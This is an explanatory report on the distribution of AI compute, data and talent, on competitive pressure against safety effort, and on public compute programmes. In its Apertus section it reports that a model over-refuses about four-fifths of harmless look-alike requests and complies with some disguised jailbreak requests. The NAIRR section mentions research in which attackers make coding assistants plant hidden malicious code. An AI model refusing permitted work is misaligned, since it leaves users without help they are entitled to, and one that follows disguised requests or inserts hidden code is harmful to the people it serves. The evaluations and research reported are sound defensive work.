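# Sharing AI Compute, Data and Talent, and the Effect of Competition on Safety

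## What is being distributed, and where competition comes in

General-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, learn from very large collections of examples instead of following hand-written rules. Making one takes computing power, data and skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of these inputs for a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Companies usually pay, and they produced over 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field.

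This has led to two debates. The first is about who should have access to the inputs, the models, or the money made from them. The second is about whether companies and countries that compete to build the most capable models spend less on making them safe. An answer to either affects the other, because any organisation that gains the means to build advanced models may also join the competition to build them.

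### The three inputs at work in one model

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same total computing power. Data means the text, images and recordings that models learn from. Talent includes researchers, engineers and the workers who clean and label the data.

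These inputs are easiest to tell apart in a project that has published its records, such as Apertus. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built this family of language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first version came out in September 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which also accepts images and sound as input.

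The team started with the data. It used only publicly available datasets, checked the licence and origin of each, and honoured opt-outs retroactively. If the owner of a web page told crawlers to stay away one year, the team also dropped copies from earlier years. The researchers tested new sources of text by training small trial models, and kept a source only if it improved the results. So even selecting data takes some compute and people who can judge the results.

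Pre-training is the most compute-intensive stage of making a model. The model processes trillions of tokens (short pieces of text or, here, of images and sound), and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learnt, until it predicts the next token well. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-training its first version took about three months, up to 4,096 chips and over 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). For version 1.5, the team continued from the finished models, and the main runs used about 2 million GPU-hours. The allocation for the whole project was 9 million. The 2 million figure excludes trial runs, post-training and testing, so a developer with only enough chips for the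 main runs could not make the model.

The Alps supercomputer also serves other sciences. For about two weeks another job needed the entire machine, so Apertus trained at night and at weekends. The team later stopped training the larger model at half its intended tokens to free capacity for its next project. Xu and colleagues attribute part of that model's weakness with images and sound to the early stop.

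Skilled people got much more out of the same chips, but their contribution is harder to see in such a record because most of it consists of problems they fixed. At one point, training on 256 nodes (groups of four chips) slowed about tenfold, but only after a restart from a saved copy. Engineers at CSCS traced the fault to a limit in the network software, which they found sooner because they had seen a similar problem in the first campaign. Coles and colleagues also describe a mathematical function that the researchers had chosen for the model but that would not run with the software meant to speed it up. The centre's engineers fixed this by writing new low-level code for the function, then made it run about a fifth faster.

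Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text. Post-training turns it into one that answers questions and follows instructions, and depends more on labour and well-chosen examples than pre-training does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive. The Apertus team first trained its models on sample conversations, then rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and finally trained the models towards answers that a judge had rated higher. The smaller model went through a further stage based on a published charter of values.

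Before release, testers examined by hand whether each candidate model would be useful for, among other things, weapons of mass destruction or child sexual abuse. A single risk that was both likely and grave would have been enough to block publication. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so the testers also built versions that no longer refuse and gave outside evaluators access to them. On a standard benchmark, the smaller model refused nearly all plainly harmful requests but complied with almost a third of those that people had disguised to get past its training. Xu and colleagues state that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited capability.

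The team then published the parameters, the code, the training recipes and a list of every dataset. Running the models takes far less compute than training them. After compression, the larger model fits on one high-end chip.

Apertus is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and its data and methods are also more open than most. It is an example of sovereign AI, meaning computing capacity or models that a government supports to depend less on foreign suppliers. Its builders are not frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability; Apertus trails the strongest open-weight models of its size. Frontier developers need far more chips, and hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle) drive much of the growth in the world's supply by building data centres. The inputs can partly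 replace one another. Stanford HAI reports that a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matches a vastly larger one on several benchmarks because its makers chose and cleaned the data carefully.

### Four meanings of equitable distribution

In February 2026 the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi issued a declaration with a passage on "democratizing AI resources". Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. The passage notes a voluntary charter but does not define a fair distribution. This vagueness is common. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that companies use "democratisation" to mean wider use of AI, wider participation in its development, a wider spread of its profits or wider control over decisions about it, and that these aims can conflict.

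Someone who calls for equitable distribution may want equal shares of the inputs. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a formal study of fairness measures, defines equality as every party receiving the same amount whatever its circumstances, and equity as shares that follow need. By these definitions, equal shares are equitable only if everyone has the same needs, which is surely false for compute. A country with no engineers able to run a large cluster would gain little from an equal share of the world's chips, and shares that small might not be enough to train a large model anywhere. Equal shares would serve fairness in its most literal sense, and they would limit private power because no company could hold a dominant supply.

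A more modest demand is for enough access for a given purpose, which philosophers call a sufficientarian principle. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) formalises the principle as a requirement that every group be above a threshold, beyond which inequality does not matter. The OECD reasons in roughly this way when it asks whether countries have the compute they need to achieve the goals of their own AI strategies. How much is enough depends on the goal. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* distinguishes scaling up, so that a country can develop frontier models, from scaling out, so that more people can use compute for education, research and innovation. A university group that wants to examine how a small model handles Romansh may need a handful of chips, and providing them serves scientific scrutiny and innovation. National independence requires much more compute if it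 means training the country's own models. If the aim is to keep up with the frontier, the threshold rises whenever the frontier advances.

Developers can also share finished models, either by letting people send questions to a model over the internet or by letting them download it. Seger and colleagues describe several arrangements in between. All of these let more people use AI and build products on it. But users who can only send questions still depend on the supplier, so this kind of access does little for national independence, and it gives scientists little to inspect. Open weights give countries more independence and scientists more to inspect. Without the training code and data, though, outsiders cannot retrace how a model came to behave as it does, and Stanford HAI warns that growing secrecy about both makes safety claims harder to validate.

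Benefits can also be shared without sharing the inputs or models. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, mention company pledges to give away profits above a certain level and a global fund that would hold shares in AI companies and pay out dividends. As a non-monetary example, Seger and colleagues describe an AI system for discovering drugs that could also find new poisons. A few licensed users could run the system, and everyone could have the medicines. Sharing of this kind serves fairness, and Clare and colleagues note that money gives recipients the most freedom in how to use it, but that it may do nothing for countries that want to take part in developing the technology. It also does little to limit private power, because the companies keep control of the source of the income.

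Seger and colleagues treat public control over decisions as a separate form of democratisation. It does not belong on this list because it concerns who chooses among the options. A public with this control might well vote to restrict access to certain models.

### Safety effort and the race to the bottom

Safety effort is the time, staff and compute that a developer devotes, and the sales it forgoes, to make its models less likely to cause harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes safety research, capability research and customer services as competing for the same chips. Outsiders can in principle detect and count compute, but it is harder to tell what a piece of research is for, and legitimate safety research can also advance capability. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date to keeping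 future superintelligent systems aligned with human aims. To check such a pledge, an outsider would have needed the company's usage records and an agreed definition of alignment work.

Apertus shows that openness removes only part of the difficulty. About 16,000 of its 3.7 million sample conversations teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The team put most of the safety training into later stages, so that small share could wrongly suggest neglect. After those stages, the smaller model refused about four-fifths of a set of requests that merely resemble harmful ones, though some of them did deserve refusal. A large effect on behaviour therefore doesn't prove an equally large gain in safety. The team also reasonably keeps the criteria of its manual tests private, because they could help people with bad intentions. Forgone sales are even harder to observe, because outsiders can't tell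 a release delayed by safety tests from one that was late for other reasons.

In a race to the bottom, rivals each lower their safety effort to keep up, though all would prefer that none did. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this usually begins when one company shortens its testing to release sooner, which puts pressure on the others to do the same. The term doesn't cover a company that drops a test because the test never found anything, since that company isn't trying to keep up with a rival. It also doesn't cover two companies that are indifferent to the danger, since neither would prefer mutual restraint.

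The pressure has two main sources. One is first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in customers, data or capability that comes from developing or releasing a system first. The other is the hazard externality, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore does not count. Economists have built formal models of such races, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces these models to earlier work on patent competition. Some companies' safety policies include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably risky model without them.

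Competition between companies differs from competition between states, even when the same models are at stake. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff under governments that can impose the same limits or duties on every developer, whereas states compete for security and influence with no government above them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) therefore argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state but has much more trouble doing so between states. States may also accept more danger. The same work cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. The two kinds of competition can intensify each other, as when a government that fears falling behind hesitates to restrain its own companies.

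### How wider access bears on competition

Wider access may weaken concentrated power and bring more people to examine the models. It may also add competitors, which would increase the pressure to cut safety effort. Clare and colleagues list this, along with misuse, among the risks of sharing resources and advanced systems. But they also mention that if countries expect a share of the benefits no matter who wins the race, they have less to lose by falling behind and less reason to hurry.

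The strength of the tension depends on what is shared. Giving a university enough compute to test models adds scrutiny and hardly any competition at the frontier. Giving a developer enough compute to train a frontier model creates a new competitor by design. Sharing finished models falls somewhere in between. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that open release lets outside developers put competitive pressure on the large companies, but that a shortage of compute and money limits this pressure. Sharing profits need not create any new developers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on institutions that can correct mistakes.

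Recommendations differ accordingly. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls for sustained public investment in shared compute, with explicit provision for developing countries, to reduce dependence on large technology companies. It is part of a wider movement for what Economic Security Project's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) calls public AI, in which governments lead the building of computing infrastructure, datasets and models. Klyman, Bao and colleagues argue in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) that universities need compute, funding and talent to do research that profit would not motivate.

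Others worry most about which companies or countries will lead in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that those at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores the opposite of diffusion, in which a single public-private project led by the United States and its allies would gradually take over the largest and riskiest training runs. It concedes that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one.

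*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting of scientists, proposes cooperation that would not change the number of competitors. It assumes that some safety advances give little competitive edge, so rivals can share them much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

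## How concentrated computing power is and whom that holds back

Compute is easier to count than data or talent, but published estimates of each company's or country's share still differ widely. Some analysts count chips by owner, others by user or by the country where they are located, and a company or country can rank high on one measure and low on another.

### Why compute concentrates

A company has to pay for a data centre before it can earn anything from it, and the largest ones keep getting larger. *AI data centers*, a running series by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Oracle's capital spending, which gives an idea of what it costs to join the leading group, rose from about $7 billion a year in 2022 and 2023 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Even the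 established companies are close to the limit of what their own income can support. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

The supply of chips is also limited. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, but Nvidia only designs them. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia's rivals. Stanford HAI says one reason few others can enter any layer of the supply chain is that it takes decades to build up the expertise. Reliance on one foundry need not concentrate ownership, since the foundry's customers could sell to anyone, but when chips are scarce, more for one buyer means fewer for another. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, assumes that any extra chips for Europe would otherwise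 have gone elsewhere. The largest buyers can also order chips of their own design. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, with almost 4 million of that total coming from its own chips.

Companies that don't own chips can rent them, but long contracts take much of that capacity off the market. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of a rise of about 30 per cent in hourly chip rental prices in early 2026. Start-ups and university groups that rent by the hour pay the higher price too.

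Computing power also depends on access to electricity. The data centres that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could draw 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models where data centres are profitable and finds that the time needed to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. This favours places with spare grid capacity and quick permits. So far, American projects have moved faster than those in most other countries, though the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition are increasingly constraining projects there too.

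### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from sales. It divides the revenue that chip designers report by average prices to get the number of chips of each type, then works out who bought them. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated that, through 2024, about 21 per cent of the total came from Microsoft, 11 per cent from Meta, and 8 per cent each from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI compares these estimates with each company's capital spending and adjusts some of them. For example, it raised Meta's share to about 13 per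 cent for 2025, because at 11 per cent Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget during a building boom. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as their own. Finally, it converts every type into H100-equivalents by its peak number of 8-bit operations per second.

This method has some weaknesses. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, since memory, networks and software also matter. The evidence on Oracle before 2025 comes largely from one research firm. Epoch can't say much about how the remaining 29 per cent is divided among smaller owners, and it leaves out chips smuggled into China.

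These errors would have to be very large, and all in the same direction, to bring the five companies' share below half. The upward trend is less certain. Nvidia reported that in the quarter to January 2026 most of its growth came from customers outside the top five, and that the top five's share of its data-centre revenue fell to slightly over 50 per cent.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, nearly all of it rented.

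OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 the year after that. *Epoch AI's AI Chip Users Documentation (2026)* estimates from the latest figure that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that OpenAI's suppliers installed Nvidia models in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, and divides the power by what each model draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives almost the same number, which supports the estimate. The world total is less certain, because chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then but new chips take time to install. If that takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. This uncertainty accounts for most of the range of 10 to 15 per cent in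 OpenAI's estimated share of the total.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that, at the same date, Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier division 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The five large developers, including OpenAI, used about 6.1 million in total, which is 38 per cent of the working total assuming the shorter installation time and about half assuming the longer one. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google does not publish how it divides its chips among its own models, cloud customers and other products. The estimate for Anthropic relies heavily on a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors.

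At the end of 2025, the use of AI compute was less concentrated than its ownership. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and much of Meta's runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements. This is why OpenAI, which owns almost no compute, may have had more of it for frontier models than DeepMind, whose parent company owns more than anyone. But companies that rent compute depend on its owners, and some of those owners are competitors, as when Anthropic rents from both Google and xAI.

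Use may also become more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the total, and their share grows by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent after five. This shows how quickly other users' share could shrink, but two years of data are too few for a forecast, and the growth would presumably slow as the remaining supply ran out.

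### Which countries have them

Country shares depend even more on the method. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* adds up the performance of known AI supercomputers by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks chips through customs records and includes those that China makes for itself. Three researchers with ties to the University of Oxford instead checked the websites of large cloud providers to see which chips customers could rent in each place. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) covered six providers as of October 2023, and Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* extended the method to nine, with about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports where the newer study's 132 hubs are, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports who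 runs them.

| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Computing power of chips, by destination | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of chips, by owner | end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
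| Cloud hubs with AI chips, by location | 2025 | 20% | 17% | ITPro |
| Cloud hubs with AI chips, by operator | 2025 | 66% | 30% | The Decoder |

The cloud hubs look far more evenly spread because each counts once, whatever its size. In the 2023 census, China had more cloud regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 to 22. But most of the Chinese regions offered a chip from 2017, and none had the H100, then the newest. Eight of the nine regions in the world with the H100 were in the United States. A count of hubs is therefore a poor measure of national strength and is better suited to showing which countries have any AI compute at all.

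The census of nine providers found AI chips in only 33 countries, and 24 of them have chips suited to training. Brazil is the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with training chips the "Compute North", those whose chips are more useful for running finished models the "Compute South", and the rest "Compute Deserts". People in a desert can still rent chips abroad over the internet, but their connections may be slower. Their governments also have less control, because a state can more easily inspect or restrict a data centre on its own territory. The census leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers, so a country classed as a desert may have some machines of its own.

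Much of the newest hardware ends up in the United States. American export controls are the obvious reason China gets less of it, but they can't explain why other countries also had mostly older chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer some possible explanations from interviews with ten experts. One is that Nvidia is American and has its strongest distribution network at home, so new chips may arrive there first. Another is that early demand was also American, and once providers had built large clusters to meet it, economies of scale made it cheaper to add more in the same place. Other countries would catch up with time under the first explanation but might not under the second. More recent numbers fit the second better. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's customs estimates, gives the American share of new computing power as 60 to 63 per cent a year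 from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization (2026)* adds up the AI data centres that companies have announced and finds that the United States would have 73 per cent of their power capacity in 2030, up from 67 per cent in 2024. However, some of the announced centres may not be built, and Chinese companies may announce less.

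China's share is uncertain. Its chips use more electricity for the same work, so the Europe 2031 forecast puts China at about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. Neither number includes smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, well over twice as many as a 5 per cent share of the chips sold by the end of 2025. This larger number is a better guide to what Chinese developers can train, despite its wide margin of error.

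The same forecast assumes that Europe has roughly 5 per cent. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the single site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

A government that attracts a data centre does not necessarily control it. Hawkins and colleagues consider separately where the chips are, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the company that supplies the chips. European companies run only six of the 132 cloud hubs, although 27 are in the European Union. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment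 value. American law can compel these companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The true American share of investment could well be higher, since the researchers found no operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total. But they probably missed many projects in China, and including those would lower the share.

### The gap between universities and companies

In countries with plenty of compute, universities have little of it. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, companies alone produced 87, universities alone produced only one, and the two together produced five. Epoch AI's staff judged which models were notable, for example because they were a technical advance, historically significant or highly cited. Such a list favours expensive models and leaves out the many papers that universities publish without training a large model.

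*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that as the gap in compute between companies and universities grew, all-academic teams became rarer in the most compute-intensive topics, especially large general-purpose models. Academics turned instead to models that companies had already trained and released. The paper's main concern is that if universities can't build large models, fewer people without a commercial interest will understand them well enough to criticise them.

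The timing fits the view that a lack of compute pushed academics out, but doesn't prove it. Companies were also hiring academics away in these years, and they had more data and larger engineering teams. If those were the real obstacles, more chips alone would not bring universities back.

### Whether compute is what holds researchers back

Musser, Gelles and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies for *The Main Resource is the Human*, published in April 2023. They asked how much compute the researchers used, whether a lack of it had affected their projects, and what they would do with more money. Many said talent limited them more than compute did, and respondents often mentioned data as well. Academics used less compute than people in companies but did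 not report markedly more trouble from a shortage. The researchers who used the most compute worried most about running short.

The network fault that held up Apertus gives this some support, since more chips would not have cured it.

The survey is weaker evidence on whether compute keeps universities from the frontier, because researchers choose projects that suit their machines. A doctoral student with four chips does not plan to train a 70-billion-parameter model, so she may truthfully answer that her main problem is a lack of colleagues. This would also explain why the heaviest users were the most worried, since they still attempt work that strains their supply. A survey of working researchers also can't reach people who had no access to machines and therefore left the field or never entered it.

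Someone with a modest grant may be right to prefer another engineer to another dozen chips, but would still need thousands of chips to train a leading model. The respondents also answered before April 2023, and OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If researchers felt able to do useful work with the compute they had then, many may still feel that way, but that work is now much further from the frontier.

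A newer survey, though small, points the other way. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers about their computing resources, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three or less out of five. The team also tested what academics could do with typical university hardware. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 chips in three days, and the team found that they could reproduce it on four chips in 18 days. Better use of the hardware cut the total chip time by almost two-thirds. So some academics who believe they can't pre-train any model are probably mistaken, at least about small ones.

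Small models are enough for many scientific questions, and for these the CSET respondents' preference for talent seems sound. Research on how to build frontier models needs much more compute, because it takes far more than one training run. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. A university with enough chips for one large run could copy a known training method, but it could not also run the failed experiments through which developers find new ones.

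## Programmes that share computing power

Governments have begun to provide computing time to people who could not otherwise afford it, much as they have long done with telescopes and particle accelerators. The best documented programme is the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR gives applicants access to supercomputers that universities and national laboratories already run, and to cloud services that companies donate. It has no machines of its own.

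### From application to results

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains how to apply. The project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. Universities and non-profits of any size qualify, and some companies may. The applicant writes up to three pages on the scientific goal, the computing time needed, the help the team will want and the team's experience. At least two reviewers read each proposal.

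A committee with a member from every supplier then matches the successful proposals to machines. It can reduce the amount or choose a different machine if the requested one is full. Applicants hear within three months. Those who succeed get their accounts one to three weeks later and have a year to use the time. They pay nothing, but they get no money for salaries. They must make their results openly available and file progress reports, and NAIRR publishes their names, abstracts and allocations.

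One common reason for rejection is a resource estimate that does not follow from the planned work. Michael and Middelkoop show an excellent estimate from a team that planned 200 training runs and knew from earlier work that each would take about 500 GPU-hours. The team asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, enough for half the runs, and for time on another type of chip for the rest. A team with a weaker proposal asked for 18,000 hours on machines with four chips each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cited earlier experiments that had taken one or two thousand hours but did not say how many such experiments they planned.

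This requirement keeps people from asking for more than they need, but it also favours teams that have already had access to large machines. NAIRR has tried to fix this with a start-up allocation, which lets newcomers test their software on one machine for up to three months. The application is a short online form, and reviewers answer within two weeks.

### Four ways to divide the supply

Peer review directs scarce computing time to the projects that experts think most promising, but experts have limited time to review applications. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at seven British organisations that run or fund research computing, and concluded that manual review limits these services more than hardware does. A round of reviews can take 60 to 100 hours of staff time, and results arrive months after applications open. DiRAC, a service for physicists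 and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges the science and the computing case separately.

Reviewers can save effort by examining only the largest requests closely. ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates time on many of the same machines as NAIRR, approves most requests in under 24 hours and sends only the largest, which need a ten-page proposal, to a panel (NJEdge, 2026). This seems sensible, because a bad decision on a small request wastes little computing time.

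A subsidised price gives users more say over who gets computing time. The government pays part of the hourly rate, and anyone eligible can buy time if they think the work is worth the rest. Unlike free access, this gives users a reason not to book chips they will not use. But ability to pay is a poor guide to scientific value, and a student with no grant may be unable to afford even a low price. India relies mainly on this method.

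A reserved quota protects a group that would lose an open contest. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* describes a British access route that only micro, small and medium-sized organisations can use. JASMIN, a British facility for environmental science, gives each research consortium a quota based on its past needs and lends out what is left over. These quotas are predictable, but they give little to a field that is only starting to need computers.

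Donated credits cost the public least and give the donor the most say. Anthropic's contribution to the NAIRR pilot, for example, was access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change. Credits also have to pass through the recipient's own institution. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten access programmes, most of which offered credits or accounts from AI companies. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven did not report whether recipients used it or what came of it.

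Lavinda also tracked her own award, 25 accounts that a company had given her research team. Her university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring AI products, even free ones. She sent a request and received an automated ticket, but 18 days later she had no answer. One case over 18 days can't show how common such delays are, but it shows how a programme can count an award as access before anyone has used it.

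Programmes can combine these methods. NAIRR uses peer review to hand out donated credits and sets aside some resources for teaching. None of the four methods defines a fair allocation. The people Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed variously took fairness to mean scientific merit, equal access, shares in proportion to funding, or fit with national priorities.

### The American programme from pilot to operations centre

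In 2023, a task force set up at Congress's request recommended that the government spend $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years. As of June 2025, Congress had still neither fully authorised nor funded the programme (*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the*, 2025). The pilot therefore relied on existing resources.

CSET estimated that the machines in the pilot in early 2024 had the capacity of about 5,000 H100 chips. But 87.5 per cent of that capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. Without Summit, the total was equivalent to a little over 600 H100s. Most of the machines also served other sciences, and CSET calculated that the hours actually allocated to AI projects would have been enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, roughly once.

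The first round supported 35 projects, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on Department of Energy machines, according to NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. By its second anniversary, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports a total of about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, after two and a half years. NSF's count is lower, at over 800 research projects, probably because it leaves out teaching.

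The announcements from NSF and the San Diego Supercomputer Center count only those who received resources, so nobody can work out the programme's rejection rate from them. This is a serious gap, because the pilot may have been about the right size for the people who knew of it if reviewers rejected few proposals, but it was far too small if they rejected most. The totals also don't show how much computing each team received, so a class that used a few notebooks counts the same as a group that trained models for a year.

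A company might not pay for some of this work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that showed how an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code into otherwise normal programs. Another project, at Northeastern University, lets researchers look at the internal computations of large language models. Neither project needs a frontier-sized machine. NSF chose these examples, so they can't show what the typical project achieved.

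Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF decided to make the programme permanent. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a single national portal, train and support users, coordinate suppliers and take over tasks from the pilot.

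NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out using the award to acquire or operate the hardware on which researchers run their projects. It also excludes competitions to choose and fund new resources. The centre will have about $7 million a year, whereas the task force had proposed an average of over $430 million a year for the whole programme. The two amounts pay for different things, but the gap shows how much of the original plan still depends on other budgets and donors.

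One of those other budgets, the one for ACCESS, is also uncertain because the current award ends in 2027. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) asks whether the permanent arrangements will reach researchers at poorer institutions, and whether those researchers will know how to use them. A better portal and more training should help researchers use the arrangements, but won't provide more computing time when the machines are already full.

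### Britain, the European Union and India

Britain has bought computers to share. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 and gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time, according to *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AIRR's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The government has also paid for a new machine, Zenith, at Cambridge. AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

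In a 2026 call, UKRI, the national research funder, offered large projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. The maximum would keep 160 chips busy for a year. That is generous for most research, but the first version of Apertus needed more than four times as much for pre-training alone. Another route gives new users only part of their allocation at first. Startup Mag reports that they have to show in the first month that they can use the machine well, for instance by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours.

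In 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold within five years. The minister Kanishka Narayan repeated the target in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and said the government would spend up to £2 billion in total on public computing by 2030, including on a national supercomputer in Edinburgh for all the sciences.

The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through a joint body called EuroHPC. In 2024 the EU also gave EuroHPC the job of setting up "AI factories", which combine an AI-capable supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. By October 2025 EuroHPC had selected 19, though several of their supercomputers had not been built yet. The largest one running, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same generation as Isambard-AI's and is also used for other sciences. Start-ups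 and small firms can use the factories for research and innovation free of charge, though EuroHPC reviews requests above 50,000 GPU-hours more closely.

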